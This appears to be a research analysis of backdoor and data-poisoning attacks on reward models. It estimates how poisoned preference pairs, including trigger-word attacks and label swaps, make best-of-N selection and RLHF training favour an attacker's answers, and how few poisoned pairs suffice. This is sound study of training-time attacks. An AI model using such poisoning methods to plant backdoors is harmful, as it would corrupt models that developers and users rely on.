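The marked candidate then beats a single rival with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below z. To come first, it has to beat all N − 1 rivals. If its own score is z, each rival falls below it with probability Φ(z), so all of them do with probability Φ(z)^(N−1). Averaging over the possible values of z gives

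P(first) = ∫ Φ(z)^(N−1) φ(z − d) dz,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Perception researchers use the same integral for experiments in which a person has to pick out one signal among several alternatives; it appears in this form in *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*

| Pairwise win rate | Shift d | First of 4 | First of 32 | First of 256 |
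|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no backdoor) | 0 | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 61% | 22% | 6% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 78% | 42% | 17% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 88% | 60% | 32% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 97% | 87% | 67% |

With 32 candidates, a marked answer that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons comes first only 42% of the time, because it has to beat the best of 31 rivals, which scores about two standard deviations above the average. That is still much more often than the 3% expected without a backdoor.

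The marked answer's chance of beating all 31 other candidates is much higher than 4%, the figure given by raising 0.9 to the power of 31. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but the marked answer has the same score in all of them. On prompts where that score is high, it tends to beat every other candidate, and its losses are concentrated on prompts where the score is low.

*RMGAP* allows a rough check. For a 70% pairwise win rate and four candidates, the integral gives 47%, close to the 49% that Zhou and Li measured, while multiplication gives 34%. This only weakly supports the figures for 32 and 256 candidates, because it is a single comparison on unpoisoned models with few candidates.

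The assumption of equal spread matters a lot. Keep the pairwise win rate at 95% and N at 32, but let the marked answer's score vary by a different amount from its rivals' scores:

| Spread of the marked answer's score, relative to its rivals | First of 32 |
|---|---|
| None (always the same score) | 20% |
| Equal | 60% |
| Twice as large | 78% |

A wider spread raises the chance of ranking first because keeping the win rate at 95% then requires a larger shift, which puts more of the marked scores above even the best rival's score. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* covers a related problem with unequal spreads, in which an observer must find one signal among several intervals. In one of its examples, the best possible accuracy falls from 74% with two intervals to 58% with four.

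It matters how much a backdoor changes an answer's score, as well as how often it makes that answer win. Rando and Tramèr similarly note that a reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs does not fully capture the strength of their attack.

### The effect of sampling more candidates

A larger N makes it more likely that some candidate is marked, but harder for any one marked candidate to come first. To see which effect dominates, let each candidate independently have probability p of being marked, with a shift of d if it is. The top-ranked rate is then

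N p ∫ φ(z − d) [(1 − p)Φ(z) + pΦ(z − d)]^(N−1) dz.

With p at 2% and a pairwise win rate of 95%, this gives:

| N | At least one marked candidate | A lone marked candidate comes first | Top-ranked rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 88% | 7% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% | 32% |
| 256 | 99% | 32% | 77% |

In this model, the attacker benefits when the developer samples more candidates. The top-ranked rate keeps rising as N grows, even though each marked candidate becomes less likely to rank first. This is because there are more marked candidates, about five per prompt at N = 256, and only one of them has to rank first. Without a backdoor, the top-ranked rate would stay at 2% for any N, assuming that marked answers are neither better nor worse than the others.

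Large values of N are realistic, at least in research. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on the GPQA science questions using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. The product Anthropic released at the time didn't include this method.

A backdoor that favors a rare property can also have little effect on accuracy in a pairwise test and still often determine which answer best-of-N selects. Suppose that 0.5% of a language model's answers have the property, and that the backdoor makes the reward model rank each of them above every answer without it. Only about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one answer with the property, so the backdoor can lower accuracy on such pairs by at most about one percentage point. But an answer with the property ranks first on 15% of prompts when there are 32 candidates, and on 72% when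 there are 256.

A backdoor that barely affects typical pairs of answers is a problem for any guarantee that relies on average pairwise error. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N performs optimally when the reward model rarely disagrees with the true preference on pairs of typical answers, provided that the developer tunes N. Tuning matters because such a backdoor can take over the ranking once N is large enough. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that penalises answers the language model was unlikely to write, and prove that its performance does not decay as N grows. This penalty might hold back rare marked answers, but the proof assumes a small pairwise error and does not cover an adversary who chose where the errors fall.

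A large N also makes ordinary reward hacking more likely, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines by a threshold beyond which the true quality of the selected answers falls. Rho and Lee (2025) note in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which answer is better but not whether any answer is good enough. On hard prompts, the risk of accepting a bad answer grows with the number of samples.

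One remedy is to draw candidates in small batches and stop as soon as one is acceptable. Smaller batches would give a marked answer fewer chances to appear. However, the reward model also determines which answers are acceptable, so a poisoned model could end the search at the first marked answer.

Majority voting, by contrast, samples many answers and returns the most common one, so a property found in only 2% of candidates would almost never win. Bay and Yearick show that additional samples only make the most common answer more certain to win. But voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which rules out most open-ended conversation. It can also be less accurate. Anthropic reported that its scoring model kept improving results after voting stopped helping.

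### Ranking maps from *Best-of-Venom*

Baumgärtner and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of where a poisoned reward model ranks marked answers, which mention the target in the tone the attacker wants. They sampled 32 candidates for each prompt, sorted them by score and plotted them in a grid with one row per prompt and one column per rank. Dark cells represent marked candidates, and the rows are ordered by how many dark cells they contain.

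The following invented example, with eight candidates instead of 32, shows what to look for. The highest score is on the left.

| Marked candidates for the prompt | Effective backdoor | Weak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ■□□□□□□□ | □□□□□■□□ |
| 2 | ■■□□□□□□ | □■□□□□■□ |
| 3 | ■■■□□□□□ | ■□□■□□□■ |

The maps leave out every prompt with no marked candidate, so they show the scoring separately from whether the language model wrote a suitable answer.

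In the successful attacks, the candidates that mentioned the target as the attacker wanted were concentrated at the top ranks. This was clearest for the language model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no training on top-ranked answers. Often only a few of its 32 candidates mentioned the target this way, and the reward model still ranked them first. When the attack was weak, as with criticism of refugees on HH-RLHF or criticism of Shell on SHP, such candidates were spread more evenly over the ranks.

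The maps have no summary number, so they cannot confirm the percentages from the idealised model. They do show the main pattern it predicts, that a strong backdoor needs only one or two marked candidates. A defender could also test statistically for the contrast between clustered and scattered cells.

Some attacks left the marked answers scattered. Baumgärtner and colleagues conjecture that in these cases the language model's own mentions of the target differed from the poisoned examples in the reward model's training data, and so failed to activate the backdoor properly. PaLM 2 had written those examples, while FLAN-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, generated the candidates.

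The conjecture fits the Shell case well. That reward model scored PaLM 2's critical answers above the preferred ones in 91.6% of test pairs. Under the idealised model, a single marked answer with this win rate would rank first among 32 almost half the time. Critical answers from the language model should therefore have clustered near the top if they were similar to PaLM 2's. They didn't, probably because they differed in some way that affected the reward model's scores.

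The refugee case is easier to explain because the reward model was weak to begin with. It preferred the poisoned answer in only 72.7% of pairs, which corresponds to a 14% chance of that answer ranking first. Some of the dark cells may also have been wrong. PaLM 2 classified the tone of each mention, and when the researchers checked 120 answers from the HH-RLHF models meant to criticise their targets, it was correct on only 80%, compared with 93% for the models meant to praise. A reward model that gave a low score to a neutral mention of refugees would have been doing what the attacker wanted, but this would have appeared as a failure on the map.

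Other figures from the same experiments show how poorly pairwise results can predict first place. On SHP, the reward model trained to favour praise of Coca-Cola preferred the poisoned answer in 94.0% of pairs, and the one for Shell did so in 88.0%. Yet before any training on top-ranked answers, the top-ranked rate appears to have been 3.2% for Coca-Cola and 31.1% for Shell. (The paper in one place describes these figures as shares of all sampled answers. That is hard to believe for Shell, because only 5.1% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.)

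The stronger reward model thus succeeded about a tenth as often. Either few of the language model's candidates praised Coca-Cola, or they did so in a way that the reward model didn't detect. It is unclear which, because the published numbers don't include the share of prompts with at least one marked candidate.

### Re-ranking at answer time

The attack doesn't require any change to the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, although it can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning. Ranking errors therefore have no benefit when the system selects an answer, and whoever controls the ranking controls which of the available answers the user sees.

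The choice of reward model can affect answer quality considerably even without an attack. *PaTaRM* (2025) sampled eight candidates per prompt from Qwen3-4B and used different reward models to choose among them. Replacing a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with the paper's own, built on a base model of the same size, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval (a test in which another language model compares answers) by 5.33%.

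In a similar swap, Baumgärtner and colleagues ranked the candidates written by their poisoned language models twice, once with the poisoned reward model and once with a clean one. After supervised fine-tuning, and again after one round of training on top-ranked answers, the clean reward model rarely selected an answer that mentioned the target, although the candidates included such answers and the poisoned reward model preferred them. The clean model began to select them only in later rounds, when most candidates mentioned the target and few alternatives remained.

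The comparison isolates the effect of the ranking because the candidates were identical. It does not show what would happen if a poisoned reward model ranked answers from a language model that was never trained on poisoned data, which would probably generate fewer marked answers.

Re-ranking can also make a problem hard to find. In the idealised example with p at 2%, a developer who tests only the language model would see one marked answer in 50, but users of the full system, with 32 candidates and a reward model that prefers marked answers in 95% of pairs, would see one in three. Testing the reward model on ordinary pairs would also miss most of the effect.

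If the backdoor is triggered by a secret word, the attacker could be an ordinary user who knows that word. A chatbot's developer might unknowingly adopt a poisoned reward model from a public repository, a risk that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also raises. The user could then make the reward model favour the most harmful candidate just by typing the word.

How often this would work depends on which candidates the chatbot wrote. With 5% of its training pairs poisoned (about 2,100), Rando and Tramèr's reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 71.8% of triggered pairs. Using that rate, the integral gives one harmful candidate among 32 a 13% chance of ranking first. The true chance may well be higher when one candidate is plainly harmful and the rest are refusals, because many test pairs contained answers that differed only slightly. But if all 32 candidates are refusals,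 the trigger can only promote the least careful one. To get a more harmful answer, an attacker has to change what the language model writes, which a poisoned ranking can also do if developers train the model on the answers the ranking selects.

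## How attack success depends on the number of poisoned examples

How often a backdoored reward model ranks the attacker's answer first depends partly on the number of poisoned pairs in its training data. Each pair takes the attacker some effort and adds to the risk of discovery. Researchers report poisoning either as a count of pairs or as a share of the dataset. The two measures lead to similar conclusions about the danger in a small dataset, but can lead to opposite conclusions in one with millions of pairs.

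### From 212 pairs to 4,253

Rando and Tramèr varied the number of poisoned examples in their SUDO attack, which adds the trigger to prompts and swaps the labels. They built reward models on two sizes of LLaMA-2 and tested each on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the trigger. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the harmless answer got the higher score.

| Poisoning share | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
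|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,300 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The first 212 pairs did most of the damage. They lowered the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts by 31 points, and the next 4,041 lowered it by only another 15. (The paper's text once gives the smallest share as 0.05%, but 212 pairs out of roughly 42,500 is 0.5%, the figure in its results tables.)

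Even a perfect attack would not bring accuracy down to zero, because the model also makes mistakes without the trigger, and reversing a mistake produces a correct ranking. Suppose the model is right on a fraction a of ordinary pairs and the trigger reverses a fraction f of its rankings, right and wrong alike. Accuracy with the trigger is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1).

With a at 74%, reversing every ranking would give 26%, so the 27.2% in the bottom row is close to a complete reversal. Solving for f, the share of the 7B model's rankings that the trigger reversed, gives about 65% with 212 poisoned pairs, 74% at a poisoned share of 3%, 95% at 5% and 97% at 10%. These estimates are probably somewhat high because the trigger had its strongest effect on pairs where the model had been most confident, and confident rankings are more often correct.

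The decline was uneven. Doubling the number of poisoned pairs from 212 to 425 had almost no effect on the 7B model, most of the later decline came between 1% and 4%, and above 5% few rankings were left to reverse. Sampling error on 2,200 test pairs is about one percentage point, so small differences between rows may be noise. Rando and Tramèr did not test any amount between zero and 212 pairs, so their results don't show how few are enough for the backdoor to appear.

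Even 4,253 poisoned pairs did not lower the 7B model's accuracy without the trigger.

The larger model was no safer. With the trigger, results for the two sizes differed by no more than about three points at every share of poisoned examples except 3%, where the 13B model was almost nine points more vulnerable. Rando and Tramèr caution that larger models would need their own experiments, and results from two sizes of one 2023 model family are weak evidence about the much bigger models of 2026.

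For best-of-N, the later poisoned pairs matter more than these accuracy figures suggest. With 212 poisoned pairs, the 7B model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, one harmful candidate among 32 has about a 5% chance of ranking first. With about 2,100 poisoned pairs, the chance rises to 13%. PPO is harder still to attack, since the backdoor survived it only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, or somewhat less with longer training or a narrower attack.

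### Fewer pairs for a named company

Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested their attack, which promotes mentions of a company or group in a chosen tone, with fewer poisoned examples. The table shows how often the answer named first got the higher score, averaged over six targets and two tones.

| Dataset | Poisoned pairs (share) | Poisoned vs preferred answer | Wanted vs opposite tone | Preferred answer vs opposite tone |
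|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0 | 22.2% | 49.7% | 77.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 1,000 (2.3%) | 86.2% | 57.5% | 20.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 (4.6%) | 87.8% | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| SHP | 0 | 64.7% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| SHP | 2,000 (0.6%) | 78.7% | 83.8% | 61.0% |
| SHP | 3,500 (1.0%) | 89.8% | 91.7% | 70.9% |

On HH-RLHF, halving the number of poisoned examples barely changed the preference for poisoned answers, but the attack lost most of its control over tone. Answers with mentions in the wrong tone now beat the answer people preferred in 79% of pairs, compared with 22% for a clean model.

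The attack failed worst when the attacker wanted the reward model to favour criticism of a company. With 1,000 poisoned pairs, the reward models scored critical mentions above favourable ones in an average of 34.7% of pairs, almost the same as a clean model (35.0%).

The average in the third column stayed steady, but the results for praise and criticism changed. The win rate over preferred answers fell from 95.2% to 87.5% when the attacker wanted praise and rose slightly when the attacker wanted criticism. For praise, the standard deviation across the six targets also rose from 1.1 to 14.7 points, so a smaller attack may work well for one company and poorly for another.

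On SHP, using 43% fewer poisoned examples had a milder effect on tone but a larger one on the preference for poisoned answers, which fell from 89.8% to 78.7%. This fall hurts the attacker more when many candidates are ranked. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a drop from 90% to 80% in pairwise comparisons cuts a lone poisoned candidate's chance of ranking first among 32 from 42% to 22%.

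The number of contrasting pairs, which include a mention in the opposite tone, may explain why control over tone survived on SHP but not on HH-RLHF. The smaller SHP attack still had 1,000 of them, while the smaller HH-RLHF attack had only 500:

| Contrasting pairs | Dataset | Wanted tone scored above opposite tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | HH-RLHF | 61.5% |
| 0 | SHP | 55.9% |
| 500 | HH-RLHF | 57.5% |
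| 1,000 | HH-RLHF | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | SHP | 83.8% |
| 1,500 | SHP | 91.7% |

Five hundred contrasting pairs worked no better than none, but a thousand were enough for fairly good control in both datasets. The reward models seem to have learned the name from a few hundred examples and the tone only after several hundred more. But the number of other poisoned pairs also varied between these runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the contrasting pairs.

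Using a smaller reward model did not consistently protect against the attacks. Baumgärtner and colleagues repeated the full attacks on FLAN-T5 Large, which has about a quarter as many parameters as their main model. The win rate over preferred answers fell from 87.8% to 73.6% on HH-RLHF, and almost all of that drop came from the attacks that sought criticism. The win rate did not fall on SHP.

### Which pairs the attacker poisons

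Two attacks with the same number of poisoned pairs can differ widely in strength. Rando and Tramèr compared three ways of choosing pairs to poison: at random, only those where one answer was much more harmful than the other, and only those about murder. The figures are the 7B model's accuracy with the trigger, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Poisoning share (pairs) | Random | Most harmful | Murder only |
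|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (212) | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% (about 425) | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% (about 1,300) | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

They conclude that the three attacks perform about equally well, which is true at poisoning shares of 4% and above. At lower shares, the gaps are larger and the best attack varies. With only 212 poisoned pairs, random selection worked best, perhaps because it covered more kinds of harm. At 3%, the two selective attacks were ahead by eight or nine points. That lead may be due to one weak random draw, since the 13B model reached 29.5% with random poisoning at the same share.

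At least in supervised fine-tuning, attack success can depend heavily on which poisoned examples are used, even when their number is fixed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B in three backdoor settings. Within each setting, it varied only the choice of poisoned examples and kept their number, the trigger, the target behaviour and the clean data fixed. The attack success rate, here the percentage of new triggered prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour, ranged from 3% to 80%. Reward models learn from comparisons and may be less sensitive to this choice, but a single row of a table like the one above is still weak evidence.

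Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an annotator who can only swap labels and wants a chatbot to write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length. Their method, RankPoison, selects pairs where swapping the label would strongly favour length without much harm to the model's judgment of safety. They poisoned 5% of a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, or roughly 16,500 pairs. For comparison, they swapped the same number of labels at random among pairs where the shorter answer was originally preferred.

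| Measurement | No attack | Random swaps | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average answer length after PPO, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers judged harmful after PPO | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Selection nearly doubled the effect on the reward model, from 4.6 points to 8.7. After PPO, RankPoison's policy gave longer answers than the unattacked policy on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% for random swaps. Wang and colleagues also tried a version triggered by questions beginning with "How". Its policy gave longer answers than the unattacked one on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it.

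Even with careful selection, the attack on the reward model was weak compared with SUDO. About 16,500 poisoned pairs shifted the reward model from a mild preference for short answers to no preference.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the strongest result for a small share of poisoned examples. Their attacker also swaps labels, but does so to promote one particular answer, and success is the percentage of other answers that this answer outscores. They picked the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. With a reward model built on LLaMA-7B and a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, swapping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, raised the success rate to 100%. Accuracy on the other test pairs hardly changed.

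This result depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues point out that it has a limited set of prompts and answers, with many identical answers, so an attacker can find many pairs that contain something very close to the target. They also ran this experiment only once, because of its cost, and five times in their other settings. Those settings, which include simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, gave very different results:

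| Setting | Poisoning share | Success in promoting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product recommendations, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product recommendations, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robot "Hopper" | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot "Hopper" | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots "Reacher" and "Walker" | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari video games | 5% | nearly 50% |

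A success rate of 50% means that the target moved from the bottom of the ranking to the middle. For the recommendations, a simple linear reward model needed twice the share (10%) to reach 100%. The best way of choosing labels depended on the setting. Mathematical optimisation did best on the simulated robots, while simple rules based on similarity did better on the recommendations when the reward model was a neural network. Success fell slowly as the attacker knew less of the dataset.

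### The cost of adding pairs and of swapping labels

The toy example, in which a property of an answer adds a bonus b to its score, helps explain why 5% of the pairs had so little effect on length when 0.5% was nearly enough to plant SUDO. Let n be the number of clean pairs in which only one answer has the property, with people's choices again evenly split. Training sets b so that e^b equals the odds in favour of the property, which are its wins divided by its losses.

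An attacker who adds k new pairs, all won by the property, changes the odds to

e^b = (n/2 + k) / (n/2), so k = (n/2)(e^b − 1).

An attacker who instead swaps s labels in existing pairs that the property had lost gets

e^b = (n/2 + s) / (n/2 − s), so s = (n/2)(e^b − 1) / (e^b + 1).

For a bonus of 2.4 points, which corresponds to odds of 11 to 1, the costs are:

| Clean pairs that bear on the property (n) | Pairs to add | Labels to swap |
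|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 8 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 83 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 833 |

Swapping needs about a twelfth as many poisoned examples here because each swap removes a comparison that counts against the property and adds one that counts in its favour. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that an attacker limited to swapping labels cannot generate new comparisons. If no answer in the data mentions a company, swapping labels cannot teach a reward model to favour it.

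The number of labels an attacker must swap therefore depends on n, the number of pairs whose answers differ in the targeted feature, regardless of the dataset's total size. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, so in the RankPoison experiment n was close to the size of the whole dataset. Swapping 5% of all labels to favor the longer answer increases the proportion of pairs in which that answer is preferred by five points. The random swaps raised the reward model's preference for longer answers by 4.6 points, about as expected.

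At the other extreme, no clean pair contained the trigger SUDO, so n was zero and the formula sets no minimum number of poisoned pairs. The limit must instead come from training, which stops after a limited number of small updates. By then, the trigger's effect has to be large enough to outweigh the model's ordinary preference for harmless answers.

The calculation assumes that one number, b, captures the whole effect of the property and that training runs until b stops changing. In a real network the same weights handle many properties, so clean pairs without the trigger can still affect how the model responds to the trigger. The formulas therefore suggest which attacks need few poisoned pairs, but they can't predict how many a particular model would need.

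Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about a different difficulty for the attacker, who wants the target to outscore future answers but can only plan against a sample of existing ones. They assume that these answers are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones, and that the possible reward functions form a vector space of finite dimension d. With probability at least 1 − γ, the best result achievable on the sample then falls short of the best achievable on future answers by at most ε, provided that the sample has more than

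(64/ε²) × [2(d + 1) ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ)]

answers. The theorem justifies planning against a sample but says nothing about how many labels the attacker must swap. It is also very conservative. For a linear reward model with 20 features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it asks for about 1.3 million answers, far more than Wu and colleagues used in their successful attack on the safety dataset.

### Count or share

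The largest preference datasets look much easier to poison if attack success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset. Liu and colleagues trained their Skywork reward models on 26 million pairs. To match the smallest SUDO attack, an attacker would need to poison 130,000 of those pairs if success depends on the share (0.5%), but only 212, or less than one in 100,000, if it depends on the number.

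By the formulas above, whether the count or the share of poisoned pairs is the better measure depends on what the extra clean data contain. If a developer doubles a dataset and the new half bears on the attacker's property as often as the old half, n doubles and so does the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needs, so the share is the better measure. If the new data never mention the property, n stays the same and the count is better. An attack that uses a rare trigger or targets an obscure company should therefore need a roughly constant number of poisoned pairs, while one that uses a common feature such as length should need a constant share.

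The best-known evidence for a constant count comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. In 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce gibberish. The constant count fits the prediction for a trigger absent from clean data, but the figure of 250 is not a reliable guide to reward models, because a language model learns from every word of a poisoned document, while a reward model gets a single label from each pair and has to overcome an existing preference.

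PoisonBench, a benchmark for poisoned preference data by Fu and colleagues, points towards the share. It tests language models trained on such data and finds a log-linear relationship between the poisoning share and the strength of the attack. However, when the size of a dataset is fixed, count and share rise together, so no experiment of that kind can separate them. The same is true of Rando and Tramèr's results. (Those do not follow a simple logarithmic rule in any case, as each doubling of the poison would then have had the same effect.)

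Even poisoning a large share of the training data does not guarantee that an attack succeeds on new prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted PoisonBench's training pipeline and used DPO to train two language models on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The models learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they produced such answers much less reliably on new prompts.

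Two of Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks come closest to testing whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more for reward models. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs, in the same mix of types, to each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. SHP is eight times larger, so the poisoned share was 4.6% in HH-RLHF but only 0.6% in SHP. The poisoned models scored the wanted tone above the opposite one 91.9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 83.8% on SHP. This is the most useful measure for the comparison because clean models were at about 50% on both datasets.

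Diluting the poisoned examples eightfold thus lowered attack success by about eight points, much less than one would expect if only their share of the data mattered. This suggests that their number matters more than their share, but the two datasets compared also differ in subject, style and length of answers. A cleaner experiment would keep the same poisoned pairs and add more and more clean ones from the same source. None of the main studies of poisoned reward models, by Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, or Wu and colleagues, did this.

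Researchers who study other stages of training have begun to vary the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate separately. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did this with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens of text. It also found that the measured effect of a given dose depends on the stage of training. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model, with 32 attempts allowed per test case, was 0.2% straight after pretraining and 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning. That figure comes from a single training run.

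A poisoning percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing which examples it is measured against. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in their supervised fine-tuning data made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Only 4,500 of the 24,500 examples were refusals, so the attack used 90 examples, or 0.4% of the data. Similarly, Rando and Tramèr's 212 pairs are 0.5% of the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF but about 0.25% of the harmlessness and helpfulness parts together.

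When annotators carry out the attack, the limit may be how many of them take part. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators labelled a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. Each annotator labelled about 4,700 pairs on average, more than Rando and Tramèr poisoned in their largest simulated attack.

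## What happens to a language model trained on the poisoned ranking

A policy trained on a poisoned ranking can learn the planted preference. How much of the preference it learns depends on the training method and on what the policy could write before this training.

### How the loop feeds itself

In best-of-N training, the policy learns to imitate its own top-ranked answers and then writes the candidates for the next round. If the reward model favours praise of Coca-Cola, such praise is more common in the training set than among the candidates. The next policy therefore writes it more often, which gives the reward model more such answers to rank highly in the next round.

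Let p be the share of candidates with the target property, and F the chance that a candidate ranks first among N when it is the only one with the property. While the property is rare, its share of the top-ranked answers is about N × p × F. If the next policy reproduces that share, the property spreads whenever N × F is greater than 1. If the reward model has no preference, F = 1/N and the share stays the same. With 32 candidates and a pairwise win rate of 80%, the bell-curve model used above for best-of-N gives F = 22%, so a rare property should become about seven times as common in one round.

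This estimate implies that even a mediocre backdoor should quickly dominate the policy's answers, but it assumes that the policy learns to include the property in its answers to all kinds of prompts. A real policy might learn to mention Coca-Cola only when someone asks about drinks.

### Three rounds of best-of-N training

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran this loop for three rounds in each of their 24 settings. They had also put poisoned answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the policy had already been trained on the behaviour before the first ranking. The table tracks the top-ranked rate in seven settings. The second column gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the preferred one.

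| Target, tone and dataset | Reward model | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa, praise, HH-RLHF | 94.0% | 9.2% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Refugees, praise, HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Planned Parenthood, criticism, HH-RLHF | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Coca-Cola, criticism, HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
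| Refugees, praise, SHP | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Coca-Cola, praise, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, criticism, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

An attack counted as successful if the rate tended to rise and reached at least 10% after the third round. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded: 11 of the 12 that sought praise and 7 of the 12 that sought criticism. The rate at least doubled in the first round in 16 settings. The successful attacks varied widely, with Antifa reaching 100% and Coca-Cola 11.2%. Nine of the praise attacks ended above 95%, while the highest rate among the critical attacks was 75.2%, for Planned Parenthood. Nearly all the top-ranked answers in that attack (99.8%) mentioned the organisation, but about a quarter of those were not critical of it.

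An attacker may not want a policy to mention the target in nearly 100% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that some policies mentioned the target even when the prompt had nothing to do with it, which any user would notice. They suggest that an attacker could aim for mentions only on certain prompts, but they did not test this.

The most puzzling failure is praise of Coca-Cola on SHP, because its reward model was exactly as accurate on the poisoned test pairs as the one for Antifa on HH-RLHF. Assuming each policy reproduces its training set, the bell-curve model predicts first-round rates of about 78% for Antifa and 43% for Coca-Cola, but the actual rates were 53.1% and 3.8%. Apart from the possible reasons for its low starting rate, the Coca-Cola policy may have learned to praise the drink only on the few prompts where it came up anyway, which would have left the training loop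 little to amplify.

### Two apparent thresholds

Baumgärtner and colleagues derive two thresholds from these results. The first is that the reward model must prefer the poisoned answer in at least 82.8% of pairs for the attack to succeed. They acknowledge one exception, criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, where the attack succeeded at 71.4%. They suggest that with longer training, attacks using other weak reward models might succeed too.

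Every attack succeeded if the policy started above 5.3%. This figure is almost certainly the percentage of prompts whose top-ranked answer had the targeted property, after a poisoned reward model had chosen from 32 candidates. The paper's text describes it differently, as a share of the samples from the fine-tuned policy. But 5.3% is also the starting rate for criticism of Shell in the paper's table of results, where it is the highest starting rate of any attack that failed. A footnote and the caption of the chart that plots the table's entries both describe those entries as percentages of top-ranked answers.

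Under the bell-curve model, if a reward model has a 95% pairwise win rate, answers that mention the target would rank first 5.3% of the time even if the policy wrote them in fewer than 1 in 300 samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean language model mentions in more than 5.3% of its samples. The 5.3% figure can't support that conclusion, because it is the rate among top-ranked answers rather than all samples, and it doesn't come from a clean language model.

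Sorting all 24 settings by both thresholds gives:

| Reward model's pairwise accuracy | Started above 5.3% | Started at 5.3% or below |
|---|---|---|
| 82.8% or more | 12 of 12 succeeded | 5 of 8 succeeded |
| Below 82.8% | No such setting | 1 of 4 succeeded |

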